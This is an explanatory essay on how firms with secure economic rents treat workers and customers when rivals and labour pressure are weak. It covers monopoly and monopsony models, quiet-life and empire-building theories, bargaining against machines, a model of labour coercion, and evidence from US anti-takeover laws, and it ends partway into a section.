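# Large firms with secure rents: how they behave without competition or pressure from workers

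## What a secure rent is and what normally restrains a firm

Some firms earn far more than they need to stay in business, year after year, and no rival can take the extra away. Colonial trading companies, railways, holders of valuable patents and large online platforms have all been in this position. Economists have argued since Adam Smith about how such firms treat customers, workers and governments. A newer part of the debate concerns firms that are run by AI systems or earn their income from AI. Such a firm might avoid competition and also need very few people who could quit or refuse. Most of the evidence comes from older firms, and understanding it requires a few terms from economics.

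### Rent, and why it is hard to see

Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource, a firm or a worker in its present use. Suppose the owner of a café in a railway station makes $90,000 a year and would stay open for anything over $50,000, because that is what their best alternative job pays. The remaining $40,000 is rent. It isn't very safe, because a second café may open across the concourse or the railway may charge more for the lease. A secure rent is one that rivals, new entrants or takeovers are unlikely to remove, and a protected firm is any firm that earns one.

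Baines and Hager (2024), in *Rentiership and intellectual monopoly in contemporary capitalism*, trace the word "rent" from Adam Smith, who used it only for landowners' income, to David Ricardo, who explained that income by the lower cost of growing crops on good land than on the worst land in use. Later economists extended the term to labour and capital, which made rent hard to measure. To calculate how much of a company's profit is rent, one must know what it would have earned under competition, but the prices used to estimate that already reflect somebody's market position. A high profit margin isn't proof of rent, because a firm under heavy competition may raise its margin to pay for new plant.

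Baines and Hager avoid this problem by tracking a change instead of an amount. They look for firms that raise their profit margins while paying out more to shareholders relative to what they invest. They find that this pattern has become increasingly prominent among US non-financial firms since the 2000s. This is suggestive, but it cannot show that any particular firm is safe from rivals. Cases with a visible barrier, such as a charter, a patent or a mining concession, are better evidence.

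### Market power, with numbers

Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices above cost, or wages below the value of what workers produce, without losing its customers or workers. The high price of bottled water past airport security is an example of the first kind.

Suppose demand for a good is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. At a price of 100 nobody buys, and each cut of 1 brings in one more buyer. Each unit costs 20 to make, including an ordinary return on the owners' money. With many sellers, anyone who charges more than 20 loses the sale to someone who charges less, so the price settles at 20 and buyers take 80 units.

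If one firm has the whole market, its profit is (P − 20) × Q, or 80Q − Q². This is largest at 40 units, where the price is 60 and the profit is 1,600. (At 39 or 41 units, the profit would be 1,599.) In the table below, a buyer's gain is the most that buyer would have paid minus the actual price.

| | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 60 |
| Units sold | 80 | 40 |
| Buyers' total gain | 3,200 | 800 |
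| Profit above an ordinary return | 0 | 1,600 |
| Total value | 3,200 | 2,400 |

Buyers lose 2,400 in all. The forty people who still buy now pay 40 more each, so 1,600 goes from them to the firm. The forty who valued the good at more than its cost but less than 60 now go without, and they lose the other 800, which nobody receives.

Economists call the 800 the Harberger triangle and the 1,600 the Tullock rectangle, after their shapes on a graph. Gordon Tullock, whose papers on the subject appear in *The Rent-Seeking Society*, argued that the 1,600 may not be a harmless transfer. If would-be monopolists spend as much on politics to win the position as it is worth, the whole 2,400 is waste. How much they actually spend is an empirical question.

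This example includes workers only as part of the unit cost of 20. The model assumes that workers the monopolist no longer needs find equally good work elsewhere, which is often false.

### Monopsony and the outside option

Monopsony is a labour market in which an employer can lower pay without losing most of its workers. The textbook case is the only hospital within an hour's drive of a nurse's home, but an employer can also have this power when workers have other places to work. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) defines the power by how many workers leave when pay falls. If a firm cuts pay by 10% and loses 20% of its staff, its labour supply elasticity is 2. In a perfectly competitive market the elasticity would be infinite, because everyone would leave. Most estimates lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2.

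In the simplest model, the wage that maximises profit follows from that number. Writing η for the elasticity and MRPL for what one more worker adds to the firm's revenue:

wage = η / (1 + η) × MRPL

An elasticity of 1 gives a wage of half what the worker adds, 2 gives two thirds, and 4 gives four fifths. These figures aren't estimates of what workers actually lose, because the formula assumes that employers care only about recruitment and can influence it only through pay. Real employers also face minimum wages, norms of fairness and staff who work less hard when they feel underpaid. Caldwell and colleagues stress that an employer can have the power to pay less and not use it.

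NBER's *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* points to the costs of searching and moving as a reason workers stay after a pay cut. Workers also know of only some of the jobs open to them, and they have attachments, such as a short commute, that another employer can't match. A legal wage floor can raise their pay without reducing employment. *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that an employer with monopsony power hires too few people in order to hold pay down for everyone, and that a modest floor removes the reason to do so. If the floor is too high, employers cut hiring again.

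All of this depends on the outside option, the best alternative that a worker, a customer or a firm has if a deal fails. CORE Econ's *Unit 6 The firm and its employees*, part of an economics textbook, calculates its value for a worker called Maria over three years. Her job is worth $10 an hour to her after subtracting the unpleasantness of the work, or $54,600 in total. If she lost it, she would expect 44 weeks of unemployment, worth $6 an hour to her, and then 112 weeks in another job worth $9 an hour, for a total of $44,520. The difference of $10,080 is also a rent, but it goes to the worker. It is what she would lose if she were dismissed, so it gives her boss power over her. If Maria could move straight into the other job, the difference would shrink to $5,460, and she could resist her boss at much less risk.

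The law also shapes outside options. In CORE Econ's *Unit 5 The rules of the game*, a landowner, Bruno, wants as much as possible of the grain that a farmer, Angela, grows. If Bruno may use force, Angela's only alternatives to accepting his terms are escape or revolt. She can take another job if the law forbids force, so Bruno then has to offer terms at least as good as that job's.

Labour pressure is workers' power to change a firm's conduct by quitting, striking, bargaining or refusing tasks. For example, an engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe bridge exerts this pressure without quitting.

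### Where secure rents come from, and how they end

The most direct source of a secure rent is a legal grant. New York State once gave the steamboat builder Robert Fulton a thirty-year monopoly. A competitor ran boats anyway and took the case to the United States Supreme Court. The court struck the monopoly down, and fares dropped from $7 to $3. A grant can also expire, or a legislature can repeal it, so the holder has a continuing reason to stay on good terms with politicians.

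Control of land or minerals secures a rent when one owner holds the deposits that everybody needs. Whelan's *Megacorporations* (2021) gives diamond mines and bauxite for aluminium as examples, and adds that such control may last only with the state's protection. New discoveries, substitutes and nationalisation can end that control.

Economies of scale can keep rivals out even when no law forbids competition. A water company spends heavily on pipes and then almost nothing on connecting one more house, so a second set of pipes would double the cost of serving the same street. Economists call this a natural monopoly. It lasts until a cheaper technology makes the old network unnecessary or a regulator forces the owner to let rivals use it. Network effects are similar, but the advantage comes from the users. People join a messaging service because their friends are on it, and one person leaving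 changes little. The firm's position weakens if users move together or if the law requires rival services to pass messages to each other.

Another source of rent is exclusive technology, which a firm protects with patents or secrecy until the patents expire or the secrets leak. As Baines and Hager recount, the economist Joseph Schumpeter thought innovation normally follows a cycle in which the innovator earns high profits, imitators catch up, profits return to normal and the process starts again. On that view, a technological lead is a rather poor source of security unless the firm uses the time before imitators catch up to acquire something more durable, such as a network of users.

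Eichner, in *The Megacorp as a Social Innovation and Business History*, notes that people long expected high prices to attract new suppliers who would undo any monopoly. This happened to some of the great American mergers around 1900, including National Cordage, which ended in receivership. But most of the merged firms survived, by buying up raw materials, advertising, collecting patents or tying dealers to themselves. Some let their market share fall below half and found that sharing control of prices with a few large rivals worked nearly as well as monopoly. So a firm can have visible competitors and still be fairly secure.

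### "Megacorporation"

The popular word for a protected firm on the largest scale is "megacorporation", which Merriam-Webster's *megacorporation* entry defines as "a huge and powerful corporation" and dates to 1971. In economics, Eichner's *The nature of the megacorp* (1976) defines a megacorp as a large firm that has managers separate from its owners, operates many plants, and belongs to an industry dominated by a few firms. Hundreds of firms met that definition.

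Most readers' image of a megacorporation comes from fiction, above all from cyberpunk novels such as William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), in which giant companies have taken over much of what governments do. Gibson does not seem to have used the word. Whelan objects that the fictional picture treats corporate power as growing only where the state shrinks. Whelan's own tests for a megacorporation are different: something like monopoly power in at least one line of business, constant disputes over social responsibility, a mixture of political and economic roles, and a real effect on the lives of large numbers of people.

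Whelan applies the term to the English East India Company. Google Arts & Culture's *Dutch East India Company (VOC)* applies it to the Dutch company, which from 1602 could build forts, appoint governors, keep an army and sign treaties. Others have applied it to the Hudson's Bay Company, Japan's zaibatsu conglomerates, Walmart, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. These companies are very different, and the label doesn't predict much about their conduct. The restraints each company still faced matter more.

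### What holds a firm back

Rivals are the most familiar restraint on a firm. They take customers from a firm that charges high prices, and they make waste hard to sustain, because a firm whose unit costs are 25 can't survive long at a price of 20.

Customers also restrain a firm, because they can often do without its product. Even the monopolist in the example stops at a price of 60. At 90, only ten people would buy and profit would fall to 700. This restraint is much weaker for a good that people cannot give up, such as insulin.

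Workers restrain a firm because they can leave and because managers need other people to carry out their plans. The Pullman company, which made railway sleeping cars, owned all of the more than 1,500 buildings in the town it built for its workers near Chicago. By Whelan's account, 50,000 men joined a strike after the company refused to ease the hardship of an economic depression. A court ruling, rather than the strike, finally broke up the town. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 1898 that the company's charter did not allow it to own so much property.

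Shareholders can sack managers, and an outsider who thinks a firm is badly run can buy it and do the same. This restraint has been in doubt since 1932, when Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that ownership of large American corporations had become separated from control. In a passage that Demsetz quotes, they warned that many of the old checks on the use of power "disappear" in such firms. Shareholders also mostly want more profit, so their pressure can correct lazy management but is much less obviously a remedy for high prices or low pay.

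The remaining restraints are the law and the conscience of the people in charge. The law can cap prices, set minimum wages and break firms up, if someone enforces it. Conscience is harder to assess. Bratton finds two lines of thought in Berle and Means, one that treats managers as trustees for the shareholders and one that gives them responsibilities to the public, and these can lead to opposite decisions. A protected firm does have the money to treat people well if its managers want to.

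It is an open question how a firm behaves when rivals, departing customers and workers no longer restrain it, and only shareholders, the law and conscience remain. Losing rivals and losing pressure from workers are separate changes, though both can be called "more corporate power". Caldwell and colleagues point out that a firm can have power over its workers in a market full of employers, while a very large employer may have little if its staff see other jobs as just as good. The Roosevelt Institute's *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law* (2020) argues that antitrust law can only partly fix the problem where employers hold power even though new firms are free to enter.

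The two changes may even push wages in opposite directions. If the workers at the monopolist with a profit of 1,600 are hard to replace, they can demand a share of it. A quarter would be 400, or 10 for every unit they make. Under competition there was no profit to share, because a firm that paid more than its rivals at a price of 20 would have made a loss. By contrast, a meatpacking plant might have a dozen competitors but a workforce with no other employer within reach. Its managers have the power to hold wages down, and competition gives them a strong reason to do so. In practice the two changes often come together, which makes them hard to tell apart. When the only two hospitals in a town merge, for example, both patients and nurses lose an alternative. The monopolist may also have less than 1,600 to share, since managers with no rival to fear may not make the effort to keep unit costs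 at 20.

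## What economic theory predicts for a firm without rivals or labour pressure

In the textbook theory of monopoly, owners who want the most profit watch costs as closely as any competitor would. A monopolist that sells 40 units at a price of 60, for example, earns a profit of 1,600 only if each unit costs 20. Many economists have doubted that real monopolies behave this way, but they disagree about whether managers use their freedom to take things easy, build an empire, buy peace with the workforce, or indulge their own tastes, good and bad. Nearly all of these theories assume that the firm still needs workers, and several predict different behaviour if it doesn't.

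### The monopolist that maximises profit

A profit-maximising monopolist pays its workers about what a competitive firm would, because it recruits in the same labour market and has no reason to offer more than the going wage. It makes half as many units as a competitive industry would, so it needs roughly half as many people. The 1,600 in profit goes to the owners unless the workers can force them to share it.

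A firm without rivals should still end up with someone who runs it well, provided it can be sold. Alchian and Kessel (1962) set out this argument in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, and it is the standard reply to the objection that managers with no rival will slacken. Suppose poor management lets profit fall from 1,600 to 1,000 a year. A buyer who could restore the 1,600 can offer more for the firm than it is worth to its present owners. The argument fails for a monopoly that nobody can sell. Alchian and Kessel's example is the singer Bing Crosby, whose voice could not be sold to a better manager.

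In practice this reply is weaker, because takeovers are riskier where competition is weak, as *Rents and Their Corporate Consequences* (Roe, 2001) points out. The few large firms in such an industry often keep prices up through an unspoken understanding, and an aggressive new owner may wreck both that understanding and relations with the staff. Roe's example is Frank Lorenzo's purchase of Eastern Airlines, where labour relations were already bad and became so much worse that the airline went out of business. Laws that make takeovers harder protect managers further.

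### The quiet life

In 1935 the British economist John Hicks wrote, in a passage that Alchian and Kessel quote, that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". His reasoning was that a monopolist loses little by being only roughly right. The monopolist in the example earns 1,600 at 40 units and 1,575 at 35 or 45, so it can miss the best output by an eighth and lose less than 2% of its profit. Getting closer takes effort and attention, which Hicks thought could easily outweigh such a small gain. A competitive firm has no such leeway, because at a price of 21 it sells nothing.

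Hicks's argument explains prices better than costs. If careless buying and overstaffing raise the cost of a unit from 20 to 25 and the price stays at 60, profit falls by 200 a year to 1,400. The firm survives comfortably, but the argument doesn't explain why its owners would accept the loss.

If top managers want a quiet life, workers should find them undemanding, slow to reorganise and reluctant to fight over pay, though wages need not be high. Customers may fare less well. Albert Hirschman later coined the term "lazy monopoly" for a firm that is content to see its most demanding customers leave.

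In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966), Harvey Leibenstein offered evidence that costs drift upwards when firms are under no pressure to control them. He began with how small the measured harm from monopoly prices was. Arnold Harberger had estimated it at about a thirteenth of 1% of American income. Leibenstein calculated only 1.5% even when he made deliberately large assumptions, namely that half of all output was monopolised, prices were 20% too high, and buyers cut their purchases by 1.5% for each 1% increase in price.

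The losses inside firms looked far bigger than those from misallocation. Leibenstein called them X-inefficiency, the output a firm loses when it gets less than it could from the people and equipment it already has. Productivity missions from the International Labour Organization had changed the layout, materials handling or working methods of factories in Asia and Israel without new capital. Unit costs often fell by more than 25%. They fell by 43% in an Israeli refrigerator plant, but by only 17% in a Malayan pottery. In Britain, a study of 600 consulting jobs found that productivity rose by an average of 53%. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Leibenstein later put X-inefficiency at up to thirty times the loss from misallocation.

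Leibenstein starts from the employment contract, which usually fixes the hours but not how hard or how well a person works. Managers also have to search for the best method because they don't know exactly what it is. Output therefore depends on motivation, and people under light pressure will give up some effort for a calmer day and better relations with colleagues. Some factories that the missions had improved went back to their old methods within a year or so. Lack of knowledge can't explain the relapse, because their managers already knew the better methods.

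This evidence doesn't compare protected firms with competitive ones. Some of the largest savings came from places like textile mills and furniture workshops, which usually have many rivals. Leibenstein also conceded that nobody had shown the cases to be representative. They are good evidence that slack is common, but much weaker evidence that protection causes it.

One of Leibenstein's examples suggests that pressure from workers can reduce slack too. Research during and after the First World War found that cutting the working day from ten hours to eight often raised total output. Firms could have discovered this themselves and profited from it, but most didn't, and shorter hours came through unions and legislation. A firm that faces no pressure from rivals or workers may therefore become slacker than one that only lacks rivals.

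Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, recounts that Leibenstein's article drew heavy criticism, led by George Stigler, because it attacked the assumption that firms minimise their costs. Alchian and Kessel had already shown how to accept most of the same facts without calling them "inefficiency". In their account, a manager who accepts a lower profit in return for a pleasant office is buying something, and so is one who tolerates an easy pace of work to avoid arguments. The distinction matters to workers because some of what an efficiency expert counts as waste may be their tea breaks.

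### Building an empire

Managers with spare cash may also use it to expand the firm. In *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) examines free cash flow, the cash left after a firm has funded every project that earns at least what its investors could get elsewhere. Shareholders would like this cash paid out to them, but managers often prefer to keep it because running a bigger company brings them more power and usually more pay.

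Suppose the monopolist uses 1,000 of its profit to buy a business that yields 4%, when its shareholders could have earned 10% on the same money. The shareholders lose 60 a year, and the managers have a larger company to run. Jensen expected diversification programmes to lose money more often than expansion in a firm's own line of business. He saw debt as one remedy, because it commits managers to paying the cash out. A firm can skip a dividend, but its lenders can take it to court if it skips an interest payment.

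An empire builder hires more people than a profit-maximiser would and offers more promotions. But some of these jobs depend on unprofitable investments, so they are at risk if a new owner or a lender gains control.

Hicks and Jensen both assume that nobody watches managers closely, but they predict opposite things about investment. Hicks's manager wants a quiet life and so builds few new plants and closes few old ones, while Jensen's wants a larger firm and so buys and builds too much. Among American firms, Baines and Hager found higher margins and larger payouts relative to investment. This pattern fits neither prediction very well and looks more like what would happen if shareholders were getting their way.

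### A fight over who gets the rent

Roe examines who inside a firm gets its monopoly profit. Managers, employees and shareholders all want it, and shareholders are poorly placed to claim it. Economists often leave out this conflict by treating the firm as one person who keeps the profit.

Suppose a monopoly could return 25% a year on its capital and investors require 10%. Its managers can waste or give away 15 percentage points of that return before investors refuse to lend to the firm or buy its new shares. People who buy existing shares don't bear the loss either, because they pay less for them. In another of Roe's examples, a monopoly that cost $50 to build could earn $10 a year, so buyers who want a 10% return would pay $100 for it. If they expect managerial slack to reduce earnings by $2.50 a year, they pay $75. They still earn 10% and have no particular reason to complain, because the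 founder took the loss at the time of sale.

A founder who sees this coming has a reason to keep a large block of shares and watch the managers personally. Consistent with this, older American research that Roe cites found that firms with market power earned unusually high profits if a strong owner controlled them, but only ordinary profits if managers did. In the manager-controlled firms, the rent had presumably gone elsewhere inside the firm.

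Some of the rent goes to employees. Managers work with them every day and rarely see shareholders. Disputes are also tiring and expensive, so if the money would otherwise go to shareholders, the easiest course is to give employees part of it. Members of the American car workers' union, for instance, long earned more than people on similar assembly lines elsewhere. Roe expects this mostly in heavy industry, which has long-lived plants and large workforces, and less in high-technology monopolies, whose advantages and equipment don't last as long.

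Roe also speculates that widespread monopoly profits make dividing those profits a political issue, with unions and left-wing parties claiming a share for workers. The evidence for this is thin, and Roe calls the data crude. Across sixteen rich countries, strong job protection correlated with concentrated share ownership, but its correlation with high price mark-ups, a more direct sign of monopoly, was not statistically significant.

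In Roe's account, workers get a share of the firm's rents largely because they are present, ask for it and can cause trouble. Distant shareholders lose out because they aren't in that position. Workers the firm could easily do without would presumably fare more like the shareholders.

### What the people in control happen to like

Alchian and Kessel offer a different reason for generosity. They think a monopolist's worst political mistake is to look too profitable. If a gas company could earn 8% on its capital but may keep only 6%, its owners lose nothing by spending the extra 2% on thick carpets and longer holidays. The owners of a competitive firm would pay the full cost out of their profits. Alchian and Kessel therefore expect protected firms to offer more job security and better benefits, and to cut pay less in a slump. They apply the same reasoning to large unregulated firms such as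 General Motors, which had reason to fear antitrust action.

A monopolist that may keep every dollar it earns can afford more comforts than a firm with competitors, but each dollar spent on them still reduces its profit by a full dollar. Comforts cost the owners less at firms whose profits are capped or politically exposed, because the owners may not get to keep what the firm saves. Spending on comforts should fall when profit drops below the cap, because each dollar saved then goes to the owners.

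Prejudice also costs a protected firm less. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker treated discrimination as a taste that an employer is willing to pay to indulge. Suppose two applicants are equally productive, but the one from a group the employer dislikes would accept 90 while the other wants 100. Turning down the cheaper applicant costs the employer 10. A competitive firm would struggle to keep doing this if rivals hired the people it turned away and charged lower prices. A protected firm can pay the 10 indefinitely, and if its profits are capped, the 10 may come out of money it could not have kept as profit.

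Alchian and Kessel tested whether firms protected from competition discriminate more in hiring, using data on 352 Harvard Business School graduates, of whom 36% were Jewish. In transport, communications, utilities and finance, which they counted as relatively protected, the share was under 18%. In the remaining industries it was over 41%. A gap like that would arise by chance less than once in 2,000 tries. But the figures don't establish whether employers or graduates caused it. Banks may have turned Jewish graduates away, or the graduates may have applied elsewhere because they expected rejection or had better openings in other industries.

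A firm with secure rents can spend them on ethical conduct as well as on discrimination. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition spreads conduct that people condemn when that conduct is cheaper. For example, a manufacturer that employs children has lower costs and can cut its prices. Its rivals then earn less, which makes them less willing to pay the extra cost of acting ethically. Child labour can therefore spread even if no manufacturer is unusually unethical.

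Shleifer's argument about competition also suggests that a protected firm can survive the extra cost of behaving ethically. Suppose that avoiding child labour raises the cost of a unit from 20 to 25. A competitive firm that does this alone loses its customers to rivals that still charge 20. The monopolist still makes 1,400, the same as after careless buying and overstaffing, so it might be impossible to tell from the accounts alone whether the missing 200 went on waste, prejudice or scruples.

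Shleifer argues that competition can harm ethics in the short run but may improve them in the long run, because it promotes growth and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, doubt even the short-run harm. In their model, intense competition generally doesn't crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of what they do, though it may lower the standards of the most ethical suppliers and of non-profits. If they are right, protection from competition has little effect on the ethics of an average firm but a considerable effect on one run by unusually scrupulous people.

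Together, Becker and Shleifer give a reason to expect protected firms to behave differently from one another. Competition pushes firms towards whatever is cheapest, and a firm that escapes it can be kinder or nastier than the market would allow, depending on who controls it. Large effects on individual firms could then cancel out, leaving an average effect close to zero.

### Pay when workers find it hard to leave

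Monopsony theory starts from the loss of pressure from workers. A firm that raises pay to attract one more person usually has to raise it for everybody, and the theory's wage formula follows from this cost of recruiting. Under the formula, if the elasticity of labour supply to the firm is 4, workers are paid four fifths of what they add to revenue.

If a firm employs 100 people at 20 an hour and the elasticity of labour supply to the firm is 4, hiring one more person, or 1% more staff, requires raising pay by a quarter of 1%, or 0.05 an hour. The new worker costs about 20 an hour and the raise for the other hundred costs another 5, so the firm will stop hiring once an extra worker adds only 25 an hour to its revenue. It pays 20, which is 80% of that. If the elasticity is 1, pay must rise by a full 1%, or 0.20 an hour. The raise for existing staff then costs 20, so the extra worker costs 40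 in total and receives half of it.

This firm holds pay down because doing so is profitable, not out of idleness or spite, and it would do so with or without rivals in its product market. A manager who wants a quiet life might not bother to hold pay down, so lax management can protect workers from an employer's full power over them. The harshest employers should be those in the position of the meatpacking plant, although a demanding owner can push a firm to seek profit just as competitors can.

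The formula applies only to a firm that wants to hire. It describes how the difficulty of leaving a job affects pay, but does not cover workers whose output the firm could get some other way.

### Pay when a machine could do the job

Bargaining theory handles that case. Suppose a worker's output is worth 100 to the firm and the worker's outside option is worth 30. Any wage between 30 and 100 leaves both sides better off than parting would. The gain from working together is 70. If the worker is strong enough to get 0.3 of it, the wage is

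30 + 0.3 × (100 − 30) = 51

If a machine can do the same work for 40, the firm no longer loses 100 when the worker walks out. At worst it has to spend 40 on the machine, so that is the most it would pay a person. The gain from agreeing shrinks to 40 − 30 = 10, and the wage falls to 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 33. The worker does the same job as before but earns 18 less, even if the firm never buys the machine.

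If the machine costs 25, the firm won't pay a worker more than 25. The worker won't accept less than 30, so the firm hires nobody.

The contrast is greater when the firm has a secure rent. Suppose it no longer has rivals and can sell the same output for 200. The table shows the wage in each case.

| | Output worth 100 | Output worth 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 51 | 81 |
| Machine costs 40 | 33 | 33 |
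| Machine costs 25 | no hire | no hire |

The worker would gain 30 from the firm's new market power without the machine, but gains nothing with it, however large the rent becomes. A firm can therefore become far richer without its workers sharing in the gain, even if no one at the firm has become greedier.

The figures assume that the worker's outside option stays at 30. That is reasonable if only one firm buys machines, but much less so if every employer does. If the worker's alternatives fall to 15, the firm whose machine costs 25 will hire again, at a wage of 15 + 0.3 × 10 = 18. Cheap machines can therefore lead to very low pay instead of unemployment.

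The example also assumes that a machine can replace each worker separately. Suppose a plant's output is worth 10,000, but it makes nothing unless all 100 jobs are done. Machines rented for 25 each take over 90 of the jobs, at a total cost of 2,250, and nothing can replace the last ten workers. Those ten could earn 300 in total elsewhere, so if they bargain together, they and the firm divide 10,000 − 2,250 − 300, or 7,450. If the workers get a 0.3 share of that on top of the 300, each receives about 254, five times the old wage of 51. Labour pressure therefore doesn't fall in proportion to headcount, and can become very strong among the last few workers just before it disappears.

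### Force, and what happens when a firm wants no work

In the models so far, the worst a worker can face is their outside option, but some employers have deliberately made that option worse. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who can do this, with slavery, serfdom and modern forced labour in mind. They call the employer's means of coercion "guns", a term that also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour the employer.

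The model runs as follows:

1. The employer already has a worker within reach. It chooses an amount of force, g, and offers terms: a wage if the work succeeds and perhaps a punishment if it fails.
2. The worker may refuse and escape, but suffers harm g on the way out. If the outside option is worth u, refusing leaves the worker with u − g.
3. If the worker accepts, they choose how hard to work. Their effort, a, is also the probability that the work succeeds. The employer sees the result but can't see the effort, and the worker has no savings to hand over as a fine.

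Each extra unit of force makes refusing one unit worse, so the employer can cut the wage for success by one unit. It pays that wage only when the work succeeds, which happens with probability a. An extra unit of force therefore saves the employer a on average. With a worker who succeeds 80% of the time it saves 0.8, and with one who succeeds 20% of the time only 0.2. The employer adds force until the next unit costs as much as it saves:

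χ′(g) = a / η

Here χ′(g) measures how steeply the cost of force rises as the employer uses more of it, and η measures how expensive force is in general, which depends on things like whether slavery is legal.

Force and effort therefore go together. As a result, the employer in the model uses less force on workers with good alternatives, even though they might seem the most likely to run. These workers are expensive to keep on any terms, so the employer settles for less effort from them. Their work then succeeds less often, so the employer pays the success wage less often and saves less by using force.

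Higher demand for labour, by contrast, increases coercion. If the price of sugar rises, each successful harvest is worth more, so the planter wants more effort and spends more on force to get it cheaply. More productive employers are also more coercive, and a coerced worker is better off with a less productive one. This is the reverse of rent sharing, where workers gain when their firm does well.

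A shortage of workers has two opposing effects on coercion. It raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, and it improves their alternatives, which discourages it. In the model, coercion increases only if the price effect is larger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may explain the long-standing puzzle of why serfdom declined in western Europe after population fell but intensified in the east. After the Black Death, western peasants could leave for the towns. When population later fell in the east, towns were few and weak, and western buyers wanted eastern grain.

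These results assume that employers can't easily observe effort. If employers could dictate effort, the amount of force they use would no longer depend on prices or workers' outside options. The model also assumes that employers don't compete to attract workers, which fits serfs tied to an estate but not most modern employees. It offers a reason why force is rarer in skilled work. Employers use more force on coerced workers who become more useful to them, so these workers have good reason not to learn the job well, and sometimes to sabotage it.

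Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume throughout that work is worth having, but their model can be extended to a firm that wants no work at all. If a is zero, an extra unit of force saves the employer nothing, so the employer buys none. This extension suggests that a firm with no use for people would neglect them rather than coerce them, leaving them with u, which is better than u − g.

How much better depends on what u includes. Neglect by one firm may be harmless to someone with land, savings or another employer nearby. But if all of a person's other possible employers have stopped hiring too, u could be very low, and no firm would gain from raising it. In the model, firms also use force only to get work out of people cheaply. A firm might still use it to take the land people live on, or to stop them from voting to tax the firm.

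The table sets out what each account predicts for workers, and a finding that would count against it.

| Account | Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising monopolist | Going wage, low costs, smaller workforce | Costs fall when rivals arrive |
| Quiet life (Hicks, Leibenstein) | Easy conditions, high costs, few plants opened or closed | Managers expand once they feel safe |
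| Empire building (Jensen) | More jobs, from investments with poor returns | Spare cash goes to shareholders |
| Fight over the rent (Roe) | Higher pay where workers can cause trouble | Workers who can't cause trouble do just as well |
| Controller's tastes (Becker, Shleifer) | Wide differences between protected firms | Conduct stays the same under a new controller |
| Monopsony | Lower pay where leaving is hard | Pay stays the same when leaving gets easier |
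| Bargaining against a machine | Pay close to the outside option, however large the rent | Replaceable workers keep their share |
| Coercion (Acemoglu and Wolitzky) | More force where labour is valuable and alternatives are poor | Better alternatives bring more force |

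## Natural experiments that weakened or restored pressure on managers

To test these theories, researchers need to know how a lack of rivals affects a firm. Comparing monopolies with competitive firms can easily mislead them, because a firm's condition may be the reason it has no rivals. Suppose a refinery has such good managers that its rivals give up. It now has no competitors and very low costs, so a researcher might conclude that monopoly makes managers diligent. In a dying industry, the researcher could make the opposite mistake. Most firms leave, and the last one has the market to itself but loses money, so monopoly appears to make managers lazy.

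A natural experiment is an event that changes the pressure on some firms, for reasons unrelated to their performance, while similar firms are unaffected. Researchers compare the changes in each group instead of the levels. If pay rises by 5% at the affected firms and by 4% at the others over the same years, they attribute the difference of 1 percentage point to the event. This assumes that pay would otherwise have grown equally fast in both groups, and most disputes about such studies concern that assumption.

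Two events in North America in the 1980s come close to natural experiments in how pressure affects managers. New state laws made American companies harder to take over, which took pressure off their managers. A slump in steel exposed the iron mines around the Great Lakes to competition from foreign ore for the first time in nearly a century.

### Laws that protected managers from takeovers

In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against the wishes of its managers, who often lose their jobs. Many corporate raiders of the 1980s borrowed heavily to do this and planned to repay the debt by selling parts of the company. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states passed "business combination" laws that made these takeovers harder. Once a raider's stake passed a set threshold, the law barred mergers and large asset sales between the raider and the company for three to five years, unless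 the board had agreed beforehand. Managers have a lot of influence over boards, so the laws nearly gave managers a veto over these takeovers.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study how managers behave when takeover is less of a threat. A state law covers nearly every firm chartered in that state, whatever its prospects, while a firm's own takeover defences may be adopted because its managers expect bad results. The law also applies wherever the firm's factories are. For example, a firm chartered in Delaware and a firm chartered in California might each have a plant in New York. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the Delaware firm's managers gained protection, but both plants faced the same local economy.

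The study used Census Bureau records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995, about 224,000 yearly observations. The table gives the main estimates.

| Outcome | Change after a law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly pay | up 1.3% |
| Pay in head offices and other support offices | up about 4% |
| Chance that a firm closes or sells a plant in a given year (average 9%) | down 2.5 percentage points |
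| Chance that a plant is newly built or bought in a given year (average 6.5%) | down 1.9 points |
| Productivity, as a percentile within the industry | down 1.3 percentiles |
| Return on capital (average 21%) | down 0.8 points |
| Firm's total employment, output and number of plants | no clear change |

This looks much more like Hicks's quiet life than Jensen's empire building. Managers opened and bought fewer plants and closed and sold fewer, so their plants grew older on average. The only sign of expansion was that head-office employment rose by roughly 8 to 11%. The office figures are less reliable than the plant figures because they cover only four separate years and don't include the offices' locations.

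The production workers' raise was small, about ten cents an hour on an average wage of $7.61. It might still have paid for itself if workers who felt secure had put more effort into learning their jobs. The productivity figures show no sign of this; they fell most two or more years after a law.

The timing also suggests that rising wages did not lead to the laws. A year before a law passed, pay in the affected plants had not changed by a statistically significant amount. It was 0.9% higher in the year of the law, 1.5% higher a year later and 1.9% higher after that.

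The wage result is the most fragile of these findings. When Bertrand and Mullainathan left out firms from states that never passed a law, the estimate for production workers shrank to 0.6%, which they could not distinguish from zero. The results for plant openings, closures and productivity held up. Their earlier paper, *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?* (1998), used firm-level data and found that the laws raised annual pay by 1 to 2%, or about $500. This gives the wage result some support, but the two papers rely on the same laws, so a flaw in the design would affect both.

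### The effect depended on competition

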